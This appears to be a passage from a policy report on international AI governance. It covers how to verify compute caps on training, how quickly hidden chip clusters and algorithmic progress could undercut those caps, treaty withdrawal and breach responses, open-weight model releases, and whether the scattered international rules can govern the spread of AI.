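Scher also recommends checking the code for every training run on monitored chips. A secret laboratory might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would probably need a large data centre to make full use of it, and inspectors there could notice the unfamiliar method. The check would fail if the laboratory had enough hidden chips.

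Early-stage research is almost impossible to detect this way. Scher cites a study of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and the draft would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would still need more chips to find out which were useful.

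Scher remains uncertain how well countries could verify a research ban, and warns that governments could misuse the same methods to suppress legitimate research.

### How long a small cluster would need

Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft leaves unmonitored, would need two years to reach its limit of 10²⁴ operations. That figure follows from four steps:

1. One H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and twice as many on 8-bit numbers.
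2. Sixteen H100s can therefore perform up to 3.16 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second.
3. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume half that speed, or 1.58 × 10¹⁶.
4. Dividing 10²⁴ by 1.58 × 10¹⁶ gives about 63 million seconds, or two years.

The same 16 chips would reach the lower limit for further training of an existing model, 10²³ operations, in 73 days. Larger hidden clusters would be much faster:

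| H100s | Time to 10²³ operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Visible to satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | No |
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days | No |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | Doubtful |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | Usually, unless hidden |

Sixteen H100s would need two years to break the main limit. That is long enough to discourage most people, but it protects the agreement only if inspectors can find clusters much larger than 16 chips. A container with 100 H100s would break the limit in less than four months.

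### How better methods weaken a fixed limit

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures how fast better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. It looks for newer models that match older ones with less computing and fits a trend to them. Estimates of the yearly improvement vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites roughly two to six times, Scher and colleagues use three, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60.

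Suppose a certain ability takes 10²⁴ operations today. If the required computing falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *n* years 16 H100s would need 731 days divided by *g*ⁿ:

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 times | 8 months | 81 days | 27 days |
| 6 times | 4 months | 20 days | 3 days |
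| 60 times | 12 days | 5 hours | 5 minutes |

Few people would expect a 60-fold improvement three years in a row, but a threefold improvement each year is among the middle estimates. At that rate, training a model with the same ability would take less than 10²² operations after a little over four years, so a developer could do it without telling anyone. Governments would have to reduce the unmonitored limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three to keep the original two-year delay. *The Closing Window* argues that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train such a model.

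These calculations may be too pessimistic for small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that the benefit of both depends on the scale of training. A laboratory with 16 chips might therefore gain less than the average. MIRI's research ban would also slow progress if people obeyed it.

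But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would shorten the two years to about 100 days, perhaps before inspectors knew about it.

### How the agreement would end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons for ending such limits. The agreement may have achieved its purpose, so that the parties can safely relax it, or a state may want to leave while the danger remains. Finke wants rules that make it more likely that the limits end safely and less likely that a state leaves too early.

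A relaxation condition determines when the parties raise the limit on training, and a termination condition ends the agreement altogether. Finke judges possible conditions by four aims, in this order of importance:

- Accuracy: the condition reflects whether the danger has really fallen.
- Sovereignty: states keep enough freedom to change their minds.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
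- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Withdrawal clauses protect sovereignty well. Several arms treaties let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Governments are more willing to join a treaty they can lawfully leave, and they have less reason to cheat. But the clause is weak on accuracy, because a state can leave while AI is as dangerous as ever, and on verifiability, because other states may dispute its reasons.

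The United States used a withdrawal clause in 2002 to leave a treaty limiting missile defences. In 2003, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal.

A fixed end date for a pause in AI training is easy to verify, but it may arrive before AI is any safer, and companies could prepare to resume training the next day. Evidence of progress on safety would be the most accurate condition for ending the pause, but experts disagree about what would count as enough.

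Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a leading AI data centre, and members might need to respond if a state outside the agreement started building one.

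MIRI's draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. A departing state would also have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This protects the other parties better, but a government that wanted to resume training might prefer cheating to withdrawing.

Finke's terms are easier to accept, but they have the opposite weakness. A state that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse an extension. The parties could instead keep the limits in force until they agreed on a condition, but then a single state could keep them in place indefinitely. The United States and China seem more likely to sign Finke's version than this one.

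### Responses to a breach

Under MIRI's draft, an accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council found a breach, it could order closer monitoring, demand that the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. These decisions also require consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself, though other parties could still act on their own.

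Refusing to sell the state more chips is the safest response, but it does nothing about the chips the state already has. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 10,000 H100s could exceed the training limit in little more than a day. In about four months it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, similar in scale to those behind some of the largest known models. Refusing sales would also give the government another reason to develop its own chip industry.

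Sanctions would put more pressure on the government but usually work slowly. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after years of sanctions, while North Korea continued testing weapons despite the sanctions against it. Serious sanctions against the United States or China would also hurt the countries that imposed them.

As a last resort, the draft would allow cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. The attacking state would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat was over. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyber weapon reportedly made by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But a government can copy a model and move the copies elsewhere before a strike, which it cannot do with a centrifuge. The attacker could also mistake an ordinary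 factory for a hidden data centre. Parties would promise not to treat a justified strike as a provocation, but a government under attack might break that promise, and retaliation between nuclear powers could be catastrophic.

If either the United States or China resumed training, the most credible response would be for the other to do the same. This would require neither force nor the council's approval, but it would end the agreement, and the threat of it would deter only a government that valued the other's restraint more than a head start.

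Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's large clusters. These would act much faster than sanctions, but a hacker or a hostile government could misuse them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve before a switch is used. That would make misuse harder, but the accused state must not be one of those parties, because it could refuse.

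### Models already released

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no inspection can find every copy. Even the draft's limit on further training of such models would be hard to enforce, because 16 unmonitored H100s could exceed it after 73 days.

Published models are the easiest to examine. Any government can download GLM-5.3 and test it without China's permission. The tests could miss some of its abilities, but if a model completed a prohibited kind of attack, that would be clear evidence that its publisher had broken a rule on releases. Checking compliance with such a rule would therefore be far less intrusive than checking compliance with a halt on training. However, governments would usually discover a breach after people had started downloading the model, so penalties could only discourage future releases.

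To prevent the first one, inspectors would have to test models before publication. Testing would be practical for known companies that cooperate, such as Z.ai, and inspectors could use the register of large data centres to identify which companies had enough chips to train a leading model. Testing would not stop an intelligence service with a hidden cluster from publishing a model, though such a service would have little reason to publish its best one.

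Verification could also limit what people do with the models they already have. A ransomware gang can run a downloaded model on a few chips, but it needs many more to run thousands of AI agents at once, and it would have to rent those chips or hide its own. If large data centres had to identify their customers and watch for attacks, the gang would have to work on a smaller scale.

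## Whether it matters that the rules are scattered

No government has yet agreed to the inspections that a treaty on dangerous AI would need. For now, any limits on the spread of AI have to come from rules that states made separately for hacking, weapons, data and trade. Lawyers and political scientists have long studied scattered rules in other fields and disagree about how much harm the scattering does.

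### Fragmentation and regime complexes

Fragmentation means that international law has split into specialised areas, such as trade law and environmental law, each with its own principles and institutions. The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) calls these areas "boxes" with claims to some independence from each other and from general law. The Commission saw the split as a natural result of states solving problems one at a time, and thought lawyers already had the techniques to manage the conflicts it causes.

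*Fragmentation of International Law* (Koskenniemi, 2006), the longer study behind those conclusions, gives the example of the MOX Plant, a nuclear facility at Sellafield in England. Its possible environmental effects led to separate proceedings under the UN law of the sea convention, European Community law and a treaty on the North-East Atlantic. One tribunal observed that even identical duties in these treaties are separate, so two courts may apply the same words differently.

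Political scientists use the word "regime" for the rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow in a particular area. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) defines a regime complex as a set of "partially overlapping and nonhierarchical regimes". These regimes are connected, but nobody designed them as a whole. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) places regime complexes between a single body with comprehensive rules and a collection of institutions with few or no links.

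*The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (Nye, 2014) applied the idea to cyberspace. Nye's map includes UN expert groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement, police cooperation, the bodies that manage internet addresses and the decisions of private companies. AI governance now looks similar. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis of more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI. The analysis found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and little division of labour.

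### What scattered rules make possible

When the rules are only loosely linked, governments can cooperate on one subject while they disagree about another. Nye suggested that countries could work together on cybercrime even if they disagreed about espionage. Something like this happened in 2025, when China, Russia, Britain and the EU all signed the Convention against Cybercrime despite their disputes over state hacking.

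States can also make progress in one forum when another is blocked. Keohane and Victor cite studies which found that the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, had reduced greenhouse gases more than the Kyoto Protocol, which was written for that purpose. The Pall Mall Process produced a detailed code on commercial hacking tools while the UN was still discussing the subject in general terms.

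But flexible rules may still work too slowly. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2011) judged a regime complex better than any comprehensive climate treaty that states would realistically accept, provided it met certain standards. They still saw little reason to expect emissions to fall fast enough to limit warming to two degrees. There is much less time to govern the spread of AI, because open-weight models are months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

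### Gaps, friendly forums and contradictory duties

Each forum limits its subject for good reasons, but some acts fall outside all of them. The CCW deals with weapons, the Global Mechanism deals mostly with what states do, and the Wassenaar lists generally exclude publicly available software. None of the three covers a company that publishes a powerful general-purpose model. No organisation is responsible for finding such gaps. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) listed AI-enabled cyber warfare among the problems that international law did not clearly cover, and suggested that an existing body, such as the OECD's AI observatory, regularly check whether institutions were filling the gaps.

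Scattered rules also allow forum shopping, in which a state takes an issue to whichever body suits it best. According to Cihon and colleagues, rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the protests of developing countries. A dissatisfied state can also found a rival institution, which political scientists call competitive regime creation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* uses this idea to interpret the body that China proposed in 2025. Similarly, an AI company that dislikes one country's rules on releasing models can move to a country that has none.

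Contradictory duties are the problem lawyers worry about most. In the strict sense, two rules conflict when a party can obey one only by breaking the other, as can happen to a cloud provider that receives an American warrant for European records. Koskenniemi prefers a wider definition that also includes rules suggesting different ways of dealing with the same problem. The Montreal Protocol is an example of this wider kind of conflict. It encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and states took decades to correct this.

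The rules that affect AI have competing aims. The EU's proposed cloud law would encourage public bodies to use open-source components, while norm (i) asks states to prevent the proliferation of malicious tools. The International Law Commission advises lawyers to read such rules as compatible wherever possible and otherwise usually to prefer the more specific one. That advice helps when two rules apply to the same act, but the more common problem with AI diffusion is that no rule applies.

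### Consensus in several forums

The Global Mechanism, the CCW and the Wassenaar Arrangement all decide by consensus. Russia and the United States take part in all three, and China in the first two. Governments usually object because of their interests, which stay the same from one forum to the next, so three forums offer fewer than three real chances of agreement. If China blocked a limit on publishing AI models in the Global Mechanism, the limit would probably fail in the CCW as well.

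Willing states can leave a blocked forum and negotiate among themselves, as they did on landmines. This avoids the veto, but the state that used it does not take part. The approach works well when the willing states control something essential, as the buyers of spyware do, but badly when the companies to be regulated are in the state that refuses to join, as they could well be with open-weight models.

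Separate forums also make it harder to trade one concession for another, such as Chinese restraint in releasing models for easier access to American chips. The United States decides on its chip licences by itself, and no forum has authority over the release of models. The two governments could negotiate both in their bilateral AI dialogue, which is probably the best existing place for such a bargain, although other countries would have no say in it.

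### The debate over a central body

Cihon and colleagues asked whether one organisation should take over governing AI, or a coherent part of it. They found several advantages. A central body could have real political power, as the WTO does. Negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules. A central body would also be cheaper for small states, which cannot send experts to every meeting.

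Their main concern was speed. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a cut of 38 per cent. Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks to be especially slow because a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and companies know more than governments. They also expected strict rules to discourage states from joining and weak ones to achieve little. They considered a badly designed central body worse than fragmentation, since it could block something better.

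In 2020 they therefore recommended watching whether the scattered institutions would organise themselves. The record since then is mixed at best. States have set up many new bodies, but Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred belonged to none. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also finds that only a few states participate actively.

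*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) still prefers a network of institutions. It draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries and water supplies, where users, officials and private groups managed shared resources without a single authority. Nye had already doubted that this would work in much of cyberspace, which has too many users and changes in ways that people understand poorly. Open-weight models seem even less suited to this approach, because a company that publishes a dangerous model may bear very little of the harm, whereas a fishing community suffers when its members overfish.

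*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) objects that commercial AI and AGI are separate subjects. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The paper argues that a regime complex describes the regulation of commercial AI fairly well, but not the strategic competition over AGI, because rival programmes have no direct contact through which to build trust. The incident channel between the United States and China modestly begins such contact. The distinction is also hard to apply to GLM-5.3, which is both a commercial coding tool and a model that can write working cyberattacks.

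Chesterman was reviewing a 2025 book by Matthijs Maas, one of the three authors who opened the debate. Maas accepts that AI governance will remain fragmented and offers ways to improve it without recommending a single design. Chesterman replies that Maas says too little about the power of the few companies that decide what to build and when to release it. He points to the Global Digital Compact of 2024, in which UN members committed to making their digital laws comply with human rights law but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. States still have power over companies but do not always use it. The United States, for example, kept its controls on chips but dropped the one on model weights.

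Chesterman seems right that whether there is one institution or many matters less than whether a rule applies to the companies. Cihon and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that the underlying problem might be geopolitical.

### An argument in four premises

Someone who thinks that the existing rules can govern AI diffusion needs all four of these premises:

1. Coverage: some existing rule covers the act by which the capability spreads.
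2. Binding force: that rule binds whoever performs the act.
3. Timing: someone notices a breach before the spread becomes irreversible.
4. Cost: a breach costs the actor enough to discourage it.

Coverage and binding force are legal questions, while timing and cost depend on monitoring and politics. The International Law Commission also separates coverage from binding force, calling a rule "valid" for a situation if it covers the facts and "applicable" if it binds those involved.

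In general, a single rule has to satisfy all four premises. Norm (i) mentions proliferation but places no legal duty on companies. American export licensing rules bind companies but exempt published software. Combining the two does not produce a rule that forbids a company to publish.

The argument also has to hold for every way a model can spread. A perfect defence against theft would achieve little if a rival published an equally capable model the next month.

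### One model and four routes

Suppose an American company trains a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. The capability could then spread in four ways.

| Route | Closest existing rule | Premises that fail | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes the weights | The EU's AI Act | Timing, and binding force for companies with no European business | People can copy the file before a regulator acts |
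| A foreign state steals the weights | Sovereignty as a rule | Coverage (disputed), timing and usually cost | States disagree about harmless-looking intrusions, and copying may go unnoticed |
| The company rents access to foreign users | A BIS letter to the company | Coverage | No general rule applies, and access may not be an export |
| A foreign developer rebuilds the capability on bought chips | American chip licences | Coverage and, for the most part, binding force | The licence concerns the chips, not the training, and mainly binds the seller |

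No international rule clearly covers the company's decision to post the weights. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it requires companies that put the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market to assess and reduce systemic risks, even if they publish the weights. Companies that don't comply can face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the Act does not require a regulator to approve the release first, so an order to withdraw the model would probably come after people had copied it.

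Customary international law binds states, but the disagreement over sovereignty leaves it unclear whether that law covers an intelligence service's theft of a company's model weights. Even a clear prohibition would be invoked too late if the company discovered the theft only after the weights had been copied.

The thief also usually faces few consequences. Nye recalls that during the Cold War the American and Soviet governments limited the friction from spying by expelling each other's diplomats. By 2014 no similar custom had developed for cyber espionage, and he attributed this to how easy and relatively safe it was.

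Renting out access to a model comes closest to fitting the argument. The company can close accounts, and the American government can impose a heavy burden on the company, as it did on Anthropic in June. But no rule applies in advance, because the company may generally sell access to foreigners until BIS chooses to send it a letter. Such a letter would not bind a Chinese company that rented out a similar model on its own chips.

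A foreign laboratory might train an equally capable model without copying anything. If it bought its chips lawfully, neither the purchase nor the training breaks any rule. If a smuggler supplied them, American prosecutors can charge the smuggler, but the laboratory keeps the model. Chip licences may delay the laboratory, but they do not stop it from publishing the finished model.

### Objections and replies

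One objection is that the test demands too much. Laws against burglary are useful even though burglaries continue, and rules on AI could be useful if they gave defenders a few more months. This is correct, and it justifies more of the existing rules than the table suggests. Chip licences can slow a rival even if they cannot stop it. But the delay ends once the rival can get the capability another way, for example if the original company publishes its model.

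Companies often follow standards that do not bind them, so the requirement of binding force may also seem too strict. Investors, customers and employees can punish a careless release. Chesterman notes that modern human rights law grew partly from commitments that demanded little, which is why many states accepted them. Voluntary AI standards could develop in the same way, especially among companies that sell to cautious customers such as banks. However, human rights norms took much of a century to develop, and customers have less influence over a company that gives its model away.

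A more promising reply is that governments could use one rule to fill the gap in another. Cihon and colleagues pointed out that control over computing power affects almost every use of AI. BIS already attaches conditions to some chip licences. It could add a condition that the buyer must not publish any powerful model trained on those chips without having it tested first.

The condition would cover publication and bind the buyer. Testers could find the danger before release, and a buyer that broke the promise would risk losing future chips. All four premises might then hold for a national AI programme that depends on Nvidia. They would not hold for Z.ai, which is already on the Entity List, or for a laboratory with enough Chinese chips. An American developer that buys its chips at home needs no export licence, so the condition would not bind it. Other governments might also resent a condition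 that Washington did not impose on its own companies.

Governments could instead wait to adopt the missing rule until a serious attack shows they need it. Chesterman argues that major changes to international institutions require a crisis, as the United Nations required the Second World War, though he mentions the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action. Waiting works particularly poorly for open-weight models, because the new rule could apply only to models released later.

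Moving the existing rules into a central organisation would not fix these failures, though its supporters might cite them as evidence that one is needed. If the UN took over every rule without changing its wording, the company could still publish its model, states would still disagree about theft, and the foreign laboratory could still train its own model. The organisation could help by employing experts, noticing gaps and giving small states one meeting to attend instead of ten. China and the United States could also use it to bargain over models and chips in a single negotiation, but they could do that in their existing dialogue, and a new organisation that decided by consensus would still need both of them to agree.
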